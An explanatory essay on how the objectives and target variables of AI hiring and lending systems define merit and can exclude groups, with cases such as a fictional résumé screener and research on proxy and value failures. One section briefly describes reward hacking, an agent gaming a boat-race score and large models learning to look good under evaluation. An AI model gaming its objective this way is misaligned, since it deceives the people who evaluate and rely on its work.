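# How the objective given to an AI system, and the definition of merit inside it, can exclude groups of people

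## How an AI system is told what to look for

Employers, universities, banks and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets an interview, a place, a loan or extra care. Each system has an objective, which is either a quantity its builders set it to maximize or an instruction it follows. The objective contains a definition of merit, meaning whatever the system treats as a reason to prefer one person to another. The people who choose that definition can shut out a group without intending to, even if the system never uses a protected trait (a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination).

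*Hiring by Machine*, a fictional teaching case from Princeton University, follows one such choice from start to finish. Because its company, software and applicant are invented, the case is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows steps that outsiders almost never see at a real company.

In the story, US Army veterans found a technology company called Strategeion, staff it largely with other veterans and keep parts of the military's social culture. When applications climb to almost 100 for every opening, human resources (HR) cannot keep up, so the company's engineers build a résumé screener named PARiS. HR gives them dozens of résumés from present and former employees it considers either exemplary or especially poor, both in professional attributes and in "fit". PARiS rates each new résumé by how closely it matches these types and discards any that fall below a set threshold.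 Within weeks, its lists look like the ones HR would have made by hand, and the staff mostly stop checking them.

Hara, a computer science student with strong qualifications who has used a wheelchair all her life, then applies and gets an automated rejection within hours. An HR employee rereads her application and judges her equal to the company's best people. After much investigation, the engineers find that PARiS gives credit for a history of playing sport, which Hara doesn't have. It does this because veterans tend to have played sport and do well at Strategeion.

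Before they found this, the engineers had plausibly argued that they had designed PARiS not to discriminate against protected categories, and that the examples could hardly count against disabled people because many of the company's veterans used wheelchairs. But a veteran with a service injury usually has a sporting past on the résumé, while a person who has never walked is less likely to. Plenty of lifelong wheelchair users do play sport, but Hara had never been interested. A headcount of disabled employees would not have revealed the problem.

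### From a goal in words to a cut-off

Real screeners of this kind go through the same steps as PARiS. An employer begins with a goal in words, such as finding good employees. Job performance is a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, but a computer needs something it can find in a record. The researcher Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst addressed this problem in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination. They wrote that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, offers no objective assessment of "good"; it estimates whatever somebody has already defined as good.

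The builders therefore pick a target variable, also called the label, which is the recorded outcome that the system will try to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. The employer has no data on who is personable but can easily get sales figures, so the system predicts sales instead. Sales figures are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the construct. Even a target that looks like plain fact requires a decision like this. For example, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that lenders have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

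The system then needs examples, called training data. Each past employee contributes a label and a set of features, which are recorded details such as degrees, earlier jobs or words on a résumé. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and in training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs are close to the labels. The computer keeps whichever features help separate the employees with good labels from the rest, without anyone specifying which features matter. PARiS came to include sport in this way.

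The trained model scores every new applicant. The employer then either passes everyone above a cut-off or ranks the applicants and passes a fixed number, such as the top ten, however strong or weak the field. Either method can turn a small difference in score into the difference between passing and being rejected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screener adds 6 points for a sporting history and that the cut-off is 70. Two applicants each earn 68 points for their other qualifications, but only one has a sporting history. That applicant scores 74 and gets an interview, while the other stays at 68 and gets a rejection email like Hara's. Under a ranking, the same 6 points might make no difference when few people apply, but could decide who passes when a hundred people want one job.

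Systems that use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can work without training data from the employer. A recruiter types an instruction to find the best candidate, and the definition of merit comes from that wording and from patterns the model learned from its training text. The recruiter still states a goal in words, but nobody has to write down a measurable target, which removes an occasion to argue about what the target should be.

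Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans, and found that people negotiated the target as they went along and rarely weighed its ethics explicitly. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents an interactive simulator for trying out different hiring targets, says that technical developers may take the target as given and work on data quality and accuracy, while managers may not know that the choice affects fairness. If both descriptions hold widely, often no one is clearly responsible for choosing the target, the decision that does most to define merit.

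### Proxy failures and value failures

A target can wrongly exclude people either because it differs from what the employer wants (a proxy failure) or because it matches exactly what the employer wants and that aim itself excludes them (a value failure).

One system in US health care predicted patients' health-care costs as a proxy for something else that mattered. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* recounts the finding that this choice of target led to notable racial disparities, which a better target could have avoided.

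Passi and Barocas give financial-aid leveraging, a practice in US college admissions, as an example of a value failure. A university predicts how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would win that applicant over, then shapes its offers to get the brightest students for the least aid. For example, it can split a $20,000 scholarship, which would cover full tuition for one needy student, into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university collects an extra $240,000 over four years. Wealthier applicants gain at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones. This happens even when the predictions are correct, and a more accurate model of how applicants respond to price would increase the effect.

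Strategeion has both problems. HR wanted Hara, so her rejection is a proxy failure, and the engineers could repair it by removing sport or by finding a better record of who does well. But even a flawless measure of fit with a workplace of veterans would turn away capable civilians who do not resemble them, because the company regards cultural fit as an extremely important hiring criterion. The board in the story ends up with two options that match these two problems, although the case does not use these terms. It can put more diversity into the models, or reconsider whether a homogeneous workforce is worth wanting.

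A little notation shows which repair reaches which failure. For applicants with a given résumé, let $f$ be the model's score, $y$ the average label that such people would get in the employer's records, $w$ how well they would really serve the employer's aim, and $v$ how well they would serve an aim that the employer could defend to the people it turns away. With everything on one scale,

$$f - v = (f - y) + (y - w) + (w - v).$$

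The term $f - y$ is ordinary prediction error, and it is the only term that more records of the same kind, or a better algorithm, can shrink. Reducing the proxy failure, $y - w$, takes data that records a target closer to the aim. No data can fix the value failure, $w - v$, because no personnel file contains $v$. This failure is really a disagreement about what merit ought to mean, not a measurement error, and people have to settle it by argument.

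Accuracy tests can miss even the repairable part. Developers normally test a model on records held back from training, whose labels come from the same source as the training labels. Passi and Barocas use the example of arrests as a stand-in for crime. If police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same conduct, the error appears in both the training and test records, and a model that reproduces it is scored as accurate. A buyer can therefore learn about $f - y$ from a vendor's accuracy figure, but usually nothing about the other two terms.

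### The same gap in alignment research

AI safety researchers know this difficulty as part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a task, and cannot effectively step in once it is running, needs to be certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes him and adds an example from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score, and it went in circles, crashing into things and collecting points, and never finished the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such behaviour specification gaming and traces it to the difference between "what we say" and "what we mean".

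Newer systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes current models that are trained on a proxy for the true objective, built from human ratings or automatic checks, and so become good at looking good under evaluation. It defines a reward as misspecified when the proxy does not preserve the true objective's order of preference. By that definition, a hiring target that puts two applicants in the wrong order is misspecified too. But PARiS only extended the pattern in the résumés that HR had supplied, whereas the boat found a loophole by acting in its world.

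Most of these examples are proxy failures, but alignment researchers also recognize value failures. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends, and warns that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. Gabriel and Ghazavi go further and describe biased decision systems in health care, education and credit as "social value misalignment", a mismatch with what society requires, not only with what the operator wants.

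Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make nearly the same distinction as the one between proxy and value failures. They separate direct alignment, in which a system's goals match those of its operator, from social alignment, which takes in everyone the system affects. In their example of a direct failure, a developer called Ted tries to prevent racial bias in a résumé screener by leaving race out of the data, but the model picks up the bias through names, addresses and colleges. In their example of a social failure, Mark's recommendation system holds users' attention as he intended but also increases political polarisation. A better implementation would fix Ted's problem, but Mark's system already does what he wants, and because his interests conflict with other people's, the remedy has to come from outside pressure such as norms or law.

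This means a reviewer cannot classify a failure by looking only at the software. Ted's screener counts as a direct failure only because Ted cared about bias. If an employer who did not care used the same program, it would be working as that employer wished. The reviewer therefore has to find out what the employer wanted, preferably from something written before the results came in, because an employer can easily say afterwards that it did not intend them.

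### Where discrimination enters data mining

Discrimination can enter an AI system at several points, including the choice of target. The usual list comes from Barocas and Selbst, whose testimony names four points, plus deliberate misuse.

Choosing the target is part of defining the problem, which is the first step. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often. The definition then counts against them even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

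Learning from examples can go wrong in two ways. The labels may reflect prejudice, as when managers underrate disabled staff who perform as well as others, and the computer cannot detect this. Or the sample may be skewed, with very few members of some group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s built a program from its own past admission decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

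Barocas and Selbst's third point is that the features may be too coarse to tell people apart, a problem they call granularity. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so this measure misses more of the able people among them. More detailed features would help, but they cost money to collect, unlike the name of a university.

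The fourth point is proxies, in a different sense of the word. Barocas and Selbst mean a feature that is relevant to the decision but also correlates with membership of a protected group. Evolv, which sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors. It dropped the feature, knowing that racial segregation in housing ties distance to race, but other companies kept it.

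This last case illustrates the distinction Barocas and Selbst draw between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Bad labels, thin samples and coarse features produce models that are not good enough, and better information would in principle improve them. A model that uses commuting distance may be too good, because its forecasts are correct but reflect an unequal world. When an employer wants only people who will stay, and gets them, the result is close to a value failure. Evolv had to give up some predictive power to avoid this.

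The choice of target determines much of what happens at the other points, because it decides which past employees count as good examples and which features turn out to be predictive. Barocas and Selbst also see an opportunity in this choice. Reasonable people can define "good" in many ways, some of which disadvantage protected groups more than others, so data miners can try several definitions that serve the same business goal. They have to do this at the outset, before the data is labeled according to one definition.

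### Exclusion by design and by accident

An employer could also use these tools to discriminate deliberately, by finding an innocent-looking feature that tracks race or pregnancy and screening on it. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* sets such cases aside, on the ground that the prejudice lies in the person and the software is only the means. Barocas and Selbst worry less about masking than about accidental discrimination. They argue that job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an elaborate and costly disguise. Their argument dates from 2015 and rests on incentives rather than a count of cases, and the cost of building such a disguise has surely fallen since.

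Unintended exclusion is harder to trace because nobody decided to exclude anyone. Barocas and Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that it is almost always a by-product of how the algorithm is used rather than a programmer's conscious choice, which makes its source difficult to identify or to explain to a court. US law does cover some unintended exclusion, under the name of disparate impact. Value failures usually exclude people unintentionally too. Strategeion, for example, intends to hire for cultural fit, not to keep out people like Hara.

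Intent can also change while a system is in use. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark did not set out to polarise anyone, but he learned that his system was doing so and kept it running. Once Strategeion's engineers trace Hara's rejection to sport, the company is in a similar position. If it leaves that feature in the screener, it can no longer claim ignorance of the result, though it can still deny wanting it.

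## Deciding what merit should mean

Strategeion's engineers can remove sport from PARiS, but the board must decide whether resembling a veteran should count as merit. Every employer that builds a screener has to answer a similar question, and philosophers and economists have argued about such questions for decades.

The British sociologist Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" for *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire about a Britain ruled by a self-perpetuating educated elite. In the book, merit means intelligence plus effort. Young intended a warning, but many people now use the word as praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes a meritocracy, taken literally, as a society in which people hold influence on the basis of merit, and adds in brackets "whatever that means".

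### Desert, output and Sen's objection

One answer is that people deserve positions because of their ability and effort. The best argument for this starts with cases like a manager hiring a nephew over a stronger candidate. The manager seems to wrong that candidate even if the nephew does the job well enough and the firm loses nothing, which is hard to explain if merit depends only on results.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan defends a view of this kind. Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, illustrates it with mathematical skill, which is a merit in an applicant for a physics doctorate but not in one for a football team. The usual worry about desert is that people do not get equal chances to develop their abilities. According to Durlauf, Miller holds that a real meritocracy requires fair access to training, while Markovits argues that meritocracy lets elites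 hoard opportunities for their children.

Employers more often use "merit" to mean how much a candidate will contribute to what the organization produces. The economist Durlauf calls merit as a reward "retrospective" and merit as a contribution "prospective". For an ordinary job, the two definitions usually favor the same person, because the natural reason to say someone deserves the job is that they would do it better. The definitions can favor different people when the position changes the person who gets it, as a university place or a traineeship does.

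Durlauf shows this with two students and two colleges that have one place each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger student would graduate with a skill of 90 from the good college and 85 from the weak one. The weaker student would reach 70 at the good college and 50 at the weak one. A planner who rewards past achievement, or who wants to produce the most outstanding graduate possible, gives the place at the good college to the stronger student. A planner who wants the highest total skill gives it to the weaker student, because 85 + 70 is more than 90 + 50, and so does a planner who cares most about the weaker student.

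In general, with $f(e,c)$ for the skill that a student of initial skill $e$ reaches at a college of quality $c$, the highest total comes from matching strong with good only if

$$f(e_H,c_H)-f(e_H,c_L) > f(e_L,c_H)-f(e_L,c_L),$$

where $H$ and $L$ stand for high and low. In words, the stronger student has to gain more from the good college than the weaker one would. Whether that is so is a question of fact, and Durlauf reports that researchers have little evidence on it. This is awkward for anyone who defends selection by test scores as simply efficient.

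Choosing the best at every stage can also lower the final result. In Durlauf's model, sorting pupils into high schools by skill gives the highest average skill at the end of high school, but it also widens the gaps between pupils. If extra skill brings smaller and smaller gains at college, mixing skill levels in high school and sorting only later can produce better graduates on average. An employer that picks trainees, then team leaders, then managers, choosing each time by current record, could make the same mistake.

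In *Merit and Justice* (2000), Amartya Sen raises the more basic objection that meritocracy is "essentially underdefined" until someone specifies the objectives merit is supposed to serve, which he thinks depend on our idea of a good society. For example, a hospital has reason to treat a second language as a merit if it wants to reach patients who speak little English, but not if it counts only operations per week. Even the desert view seems to need such an objective, since mathematics is a merit in a physicist only because of what physics departments are for.

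Durlauf accepts Sen's point but thinks merit has a definite meaning once people state the objective and the circumstances. That meaning can still be surprising, as when the weaker student has more merit. Salonia, in *Meritocracy as an End and as a Means*, adds that a meritocracy needs a criterion for which outcomes are more rewarding to each person. Employers rarely think about this, although a promotion that requires constant travel is less rewarding for some people than for others.

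### Kasy's profit-maximizing employer

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (2024), the economist Maximilian Kasy examines what happens when an employer's definition of merit goes unquestioned in an AI system. He opens with two invented cases.

In one example, a company promotes the employees an algorithm predicts will add most to profit. It passes over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black, and promotes Emily and Greg, who are white. An audit finds that the algorithm rated Lakisha as more likely to have children and Jamal as more likely to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not biased because it maximizes profit as intended.

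In the other, a university admits students on their predicted grades but uses different cut-offs for different demographic groups, to partly offset the underrepresentation of minority students. It rejects a white applicant called John, who complains. An auditor concludes that the system is biased because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

The same idea of fairness clears the company and convicts the university, and Kasy's model shows why. Let $M$ be a candidate's merit, which Kasy defines as contribution to profit before wages. An employer who could see $M$ would hire everyone whose $M$ exceeds the wage. Since nobody can see it in advance, the employer uses the recorded features $X$ and works out $E[M\mid X]$, the average contribution of people with those features. Expected profit is then highest under the rule

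$$\text{hire if } E[M\mid X] > \text{wage}.$$

Suppose an employer rejects some people from one group and hires people from another group who have the same other features but a lower expected contribution. Swapping them would raise profit, so the employer is giving up money to indulge a prejudice. Economists since Gary Becker in 1957 have called this taste-based discrimination. An employer passes this test if no such swap would raise profit, even if it uses group membership itself as a predictor, so long as the prediction is right. Discrimination law often forbids using group membership this way.

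Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness in computer science follow the same logic. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would be productive and 30 of 100 from another, perhaps because of unequal schooling, and an employer identifies and hires exactly those 90 people. One common test compares the merit of the people hired from each group, and another compares how often productive applicants from each group get hired. Neither shows a difference, because everyone hired is productive and every productive applicant is hired. Yet one group gets jobs at twice the rate of the other. The exceptions on Kasy's list are demographic parity and disparate impact, which compare the two selection rates without first adjusting for merit.

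Kasy also proves that an employer comes close to passing the merit-based tests whenever its profit comes close to what it would earn if it could see $M$. Such an employer makes hardly any errors, so few can fall unequally on different groups. But real employers work from résumés and predict merit much less accurately. Suppose that a certificate guarantees productivity in one group, while only three-quarters of its holders in the other group are productive. If an employer breaks even on a hire with a one-half chance of being productive, it maximizes its profit with that information by hiring every holder. The people it hires will still differ in merit by group. Kasy gives a similar example. The claim that profit implies fairness therefore holds only when prediction is nearly perfect. His broader criticism doesn't depend on that claim, because anyone who uses a test that adjusts for merit has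 already accepted somebody's definition of merit.

Kasy calls this approach the fairness paradigm and prefers the welfare paradigm, in which an evaluator judges a decision by how it changes the lives of the people selected or rejected. Let $Y^1$ be how well a person would fare with the job and $Y^0$ how well without it. The evaluator estimates both, works out the distribution of welfare that each hiring rule would produce, and adds up welfare under each rule, giving extra weight to people who are worse off. Lakisha's promotion then matters because of what the income and status would do for her. If minority students are worse off on average, the university's lower cut-off may well be an improvement, and the evaluator has to weigh John's complaint against their gains.

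Equal selection rates would not satisfy this standard either, because a group that starts out worse off will usually still be worse off after being hired at the same rate as others. The evaluator also has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much extra weight to give the worst off. The welfare paradigm therefore involves at least as many value judgments as the profit rule, though it makes them harder to overlook.

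### The case for hiring on productivity

Kasy describes the fairness definitions as an "ideological sleight of hand" that replaces the interests of disadvantaged groups with those of owners. This is too harsh on employers, who may legitimately want people who do the work well. Good work also benefits people other than owners, such as patients who need competent surgeons and colleagues who would otherwise have to make up for anyone who cannot do the job. Kasy's basic welfare calculation leaves out these patients and colleagues, although he allows a mixed version that gives some weight to the employer's profit.

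A stated standard also limits favoritism. A manager who favors a nephew has to explain the nephew's score, and a rejected candidate can cite the standard in an appeal. Such standards may attract people who expect to lose out under looser ones. Todorova's *The Paradox of Meritocracy* finds that firms which rely heavily on measured performance draw more women into junior jobs.

Hiring is also a clumsy way to redistribute income. An employer knows little about applicants' needs and can help only those who apply, whereas taxes and benefits can reach people who will never get an interview. This argument is weaker for John's university, because giving people educational chances is a large part of what a university is for.

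These are good reasons to prefer productive people, but they do not support any particular definition of "productive". Lakisha's employer counted availability outside regular hours towards productivity, and these reasons do not show that the job required it.

The same gap appears in a much-discussed hiring policy from the AI industry. In June 2024 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies labeled data to AI developers, announced that the company would hire for "merit, excellence, and intelligence" (MEI), a play on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Scale AI's *Meritocracy at Scale* promises to hire "only the best person for the job" and to treat everyone as an individual. It argues that hiring by race or gender would be racist, sexist and illegal. It also denies that merit conflicts with diversity. Because no group has a monopoly on excellence, it argues, a company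 that searches widely and selects objectively will end up with a variety of people.

Fox Business' *Scale AI CEO explains why his company will hire for MEI* reported that other chief executives, including Elon Musk, praised the policy, and US government orders have since invoked meritocracy. But *Elon Musk and other DEI critics are latching on to 'MEI'* (McGlauflin, 2024) reported that experts thought the phrase missed the point, and *A new anti-DEI catchphrase shows how confused people are about hiring* (McGlauflin and Burleigh, 2024) interpreted its popularity as a sign that people misunderstand how hiring works.

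Whoever is right about diversity, an engineer could not build a screener from the policy alone, because "the best person for the job" doesn't specify an outcome to predict. Of the three words in the slogan, only intelligence suggests a test, and the policy gives no reason to weight it equally for an accountant and a receptionist. Strategeion also thought it was hiring the best people, so the policy's forecast of a varied workforce depends on the definition it leaves out.

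### Can an objective be neutral?

Scale AI's policy promises selection "without bias in any direction". *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) examines what such a promise could mean and proposes that a system is neutral only if no value other than its own aim plays a role in how it produces its results. For example, a search engine aims at relevance, so it is not neutral if its owner moves their own products up the page.

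Phillips-Brown argues that most powerful algorithms cannot pass this test, and uses two basketball players to explain why. Jack dribbles better than Nashid but shoots worse. The idea of basketball skill does not specify how much dribbling makes up for how much shooting. Many philosophers would therefore say that neither player is more skilled overall, but also that they are not equally skilled. A ranking still has to put one of them first, so the weights given to dribbling and shooting have to depend on some value other than skill. The same problem arises in ranking a quick cashier against a patient one if the employer has said only that it wants good cashiers.

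Some purposes can supply the weights. A coach whose team can't score, for example, needs Nashid. Phillips-Brown grants this but denies that every purpose can. A child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity has no purpose exact enough to rank the pages. Employers may be better able to rank candidates, because Kasy's $M$ puts speed and patience on one scale by converting both into money. But somebody still has to choose the period over which to measure profit. The quick cashier might bring in more this month, and the patient one more over five years because customers come back.

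Even if an employer settled all of this, a screener that serves only its aim would be only as defensible as that aim. Phillips-Brown calls neutrality "a false ideal and a faulty shield", and thinks it is neither good nor bad in itself.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson reaches a related conclusion in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023). Drawing on feminist philosophy of science, she argues that values enter through a program's design, which people often suppose is purely technical, as well as through its data and the use of its output. Evidence alone never determines which prediction to make, so designers have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

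Kasy's hiring rule contains this sort of judgment. Suppose that a productive worker adds 100 to profit, an unproductive one adds nothing, and the wage is 80. Wrongly hiring someone costs the employer 80, while wrongly rejecting someone costs 20. The cut-off is therefore 80%, and the rule rejects a whole class of applicants even if 79% of them would have done well. An engineer could defend this cut-off as optimal for the employer, but the calculation leaves out what the rejected applicants lose.

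### What happens when organizations stress merit

A commitment to merit may also change the behavior of the managers who apply it. Castilla and Benard tested this in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), using three experiments with 445 people at a US business school, most of whom had experience as managers.

Each participant played a manager at a fictional company, ServiceOne, and read a list of five company values. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a list that stressed merit, for example by stating that bonuses depend entirely on performance. The others got a comparison list about regular evaluations and managers' discretion. Everyone then read three employee reviews and divided $1,000 in bonuses. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, both scored 4 out of 5. The written comments in their reviews were similar, and Castilla and Benard switched them between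 the two names so that neither set could favor one sex. The third employee was weaker and served mainly to hide the study's purpose.

| Experiment | Participants | Who got more under the comparison values | Who got more under the merit values | p-value for the difference between the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | Patricia, by $52 | Michael, by $46 | below 0.001 |
| 2: the weaker employee is a woman | 115 | Patricia, by $47 | Michael, by $34 | 0.001 |
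| 3: no mention of discretion | 101 | Patricia, by $2 | Michael, by $46 | 0.161 |

Castilla and Benard had not expected Patricia to have an advantage under the comparison values. They suspected that the references to discretion had made participants worry about biased reviews and compensate for them, so they removed those references from the third experiment. Patricia's advantage disappeared, but Michael's advantage under the merit values remained.

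But in the third experiment, which is the fairest test of whether stressing merit causes bias, the difference between the two lists was not statistically significant. A difference at least that large would turn up about one time in six even if the lists had no effect. Participants also rated whether hiring each employee had been right and whether to promote them, and on these questions the effect of the merit list was smaller and not significant. The experiments therefore give fair evidence that managers who have just endorsed merit may pay a woman less than an equally rated man, but much weaker evidence about hiring.

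Castilla and Benard suggest two explanations but tested neither. People who feel they have already shown they are fair may watch their own decisions less closely, and people who feel objective may trust their stereotypes more.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments, but studies of real firms have found similar patterns. MIT Sloan's *What is a meritocracy paradox?* describes Castilla's study of one company, in which women, immigrants and members of racially disadvantaged groups received smaller merit bonuses than white men with the same performance score, job and supervisor. In Japan, Eunmi Mun and Naomi Kodama followed almost 400,000 employees of nearly 400 firms over 12 years. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Merit-based employment practices contribute to gender pay gap, study says*, they found a larger gender gap in bonuses at firms with merit-based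 pay, but no significant increase in the gap in total earnings. Todorova finds that the performance-driven firms that attract junior women are less likely to promote them to senior positions. She thinks this is partly because such firms reward traits like self-promotion. Because firms choose their own pay systems, these studies are weaker evidence than an experiment would be that the emphasis on merit caused the gaps.

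If managers pay women smaller bonuses than men for the same performance score, a screener trained on those bonuses will learn to undervalue women too. Builders may be drawn to bonuses as a target variable because they are numerical, already on file and appear to reflect the company's own judgment of merit.

### What to write down before choosing data

Castilla advises organizations to define their criteria before they measure anyone. For an AI system, that means defining them before anyone picks a dataset. A designer should answer three questions in writing: merit for what, judged by whom, and under which working conditions?

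An answer to "merit for what?" should specify an outcome, a period and the people who benefit. "Solves customers' problems so that they don't have to call again within a month" is specific enough to argue with, unlike "excellent". If several outcomes matter, the designer should record their weights and who chose them. For a traineeship or promotion, the designer should also state whether merit means the best record so far or the largest gain from getting the place.

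The question "judged by whom" applies to both the definition of merit and the records. Most personnel data reflects somebody's opinion, so the designer should name the managers whose ratings or bonus decisions would become labels, and find out what they were told to reward. The designer should also record whether anyone who might be rejected under the definition had a chance to object to it. Owners can answer "merit for what" with profit without consulting anyone else, but if Sen is right, other people have a say in whether that is a good answer.

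The question about working conditions matters because a record of who did well always reflects the arrangements people worked under. Equipment, shifts, training and the accessibility of the building all affect output. The designer should list these arrangements and separate what the work requires from what the employer could change. Evening availability, which counted against Lakisha and Jamal, might fall into either category.

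To answer these questions, HR at Strategeion would have had to explain what "fit" meant and what it was for before the engineers trained PARiS on any résumés.

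## Choosing and weighting the measures that stand for merit

An employer still has to turn its written definition of merit into a number it can find for each past employee. It might define merit as "solves customers' problems so that they don't have to call again within a month", then discover that its phone system doesn't connect a repeat call to the person who took the first one. If it uses customer ratings, call length or the supervisor's annual score instead, it changes the definition, even if nobody decided to.

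### How "quality" became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas observed this in a car-loan project. A company they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had poor credit scores or short credit histories, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

CarCorp's staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists said they could not make those predictions.

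CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and the team decided to predict scores for the rest. The known scores came in ranges that overlapped between suppliers. Business analysts then cited market research and word-of-mouth wisdom suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. This made the ranges easier to handle because the team now needed only two groups, and a good lead came to mean a person with a credit score above 500.

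The project failed because too many people had scores close to 500, and for them the models did little better than chance. If it had worked, the choice of target would have decided who on CarCorp's lists was sent to a dealer. Matching would have sent nearly everyone to some dealer, while the cut-off would have excluded people below 500, even if dealers had financed people like them before. But matching would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, and the cut-off might have sent them customers of a kind they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is better. The team saw each change of target as a practical answer to missing data.

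### What common hiring targets leave out and add

Personnel psychologists have long called the choice of a performance measure the criterion problem. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, explains that psychologists can check a hiring test against a measure of job performance but generally have no ultimate standard for checking that measure. Critics have often accused researchers of using whatever measure was easiest to get, and Gottfredson cites one psychologist's complaint from 1957 that the field worked with great care but didn't know what it was doing.

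The table lists five targets that an employer is likely to have on file. Gottfredson reports the long-standing complaints about ratings and sales. The other complaints follow from how employers produce the records.

| Target | What it leaves out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Work the supervisor doesn't see | The supervisor's tastes and prejudices |
| Sales | Help to colleagues, honest advice not to buy | Differences in territory, shift and stock |
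| Length of stay | How well the person worked | Reasons for leaving, such as a long commute or hostile colleagues |
| Promotion | Good work in jobs with no vacancy above them | The preferences of whoever decides, and luck in getting noticed |
| Being hired | Everything that happened after the first day | Past recruiters' mistakes |

A manager can influence sales figures as well as ratings, even though sales figures look more objective. If the manager gives friends the Saturday shift, when the shop is full, the friends will sell more, and a model trained on those figures will favor applicants who resemble them. Past hiring decisions are the most convenient target, since any employer with an archive of applications has them, but a model trained to predict them can only reproduce the recruiters' choices.

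A target can also favor one kind of talent over another without any prejudice. The US military used to judge its selection tests by how well they predicted grades in training. Gottfredson reports that people often worried this wasted recruits with little academic talent, because the jobs might depend less on verbal ability than the training did.

In the early years of AI hiring tools, clients generally chose what the tools predicted, such as performance reviews, sales or how long people stayed. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) studied the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants, as the sites stood in April 2019. Eight of these vendors built assessments from data on the client's own employees. Many clients had little usable performance data, so their choice of what to predict was often narrow. Other vendors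 scored applicants on traits such as "grit" and combined the scores into a measure of fit, using a formula tailored to the client.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact. Adverse impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces a substantially lower selection rate (the share of applicants who pass) for a protected group. All the vendors that made concrete claims referred to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US regulators that an employer may be at legal risk if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. HireVue and pymetrics, for example, looked for features that correlated strongly with a protected trait, removed them or reduced their weight, and tested again.

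This can bring selection rates closer together, but it does not change the target. If a client's performance reviews undervalued older staff, the vendor would still be predicting those reviews, only from less information. Some vendors may have questioned their clients' targets in private, which would not show up in a study of websites.

### Questions to ask about a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrowed questions from the social sciences for testing whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. The first is whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a formula based on his pupils' test results, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

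They then divide validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures, into seven kinds. The table applies these to an employer that wants to measure good work by annual review scores.

| Kind of validity | Question about the review scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible to people who know the staff? |
| Content | Do they cover all the parts of good work, and nothing else? |
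| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures of good work that have proved sound? |
| Discriminant | Do they follow something unrelated to good work, such as accent? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that did not go into them, such as customers coming back? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers expect of good work, such as improvement with experience? |
| Consequential | What happens to people once the employer uses them? |

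Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an employer cannot treat these checks as simply passed or failed. Agreement between measures can also mislead, as when two scores for the risk of reoffending both treat arrests as crimes. Review scores and promotions have the same weakness if the same manager decides both.

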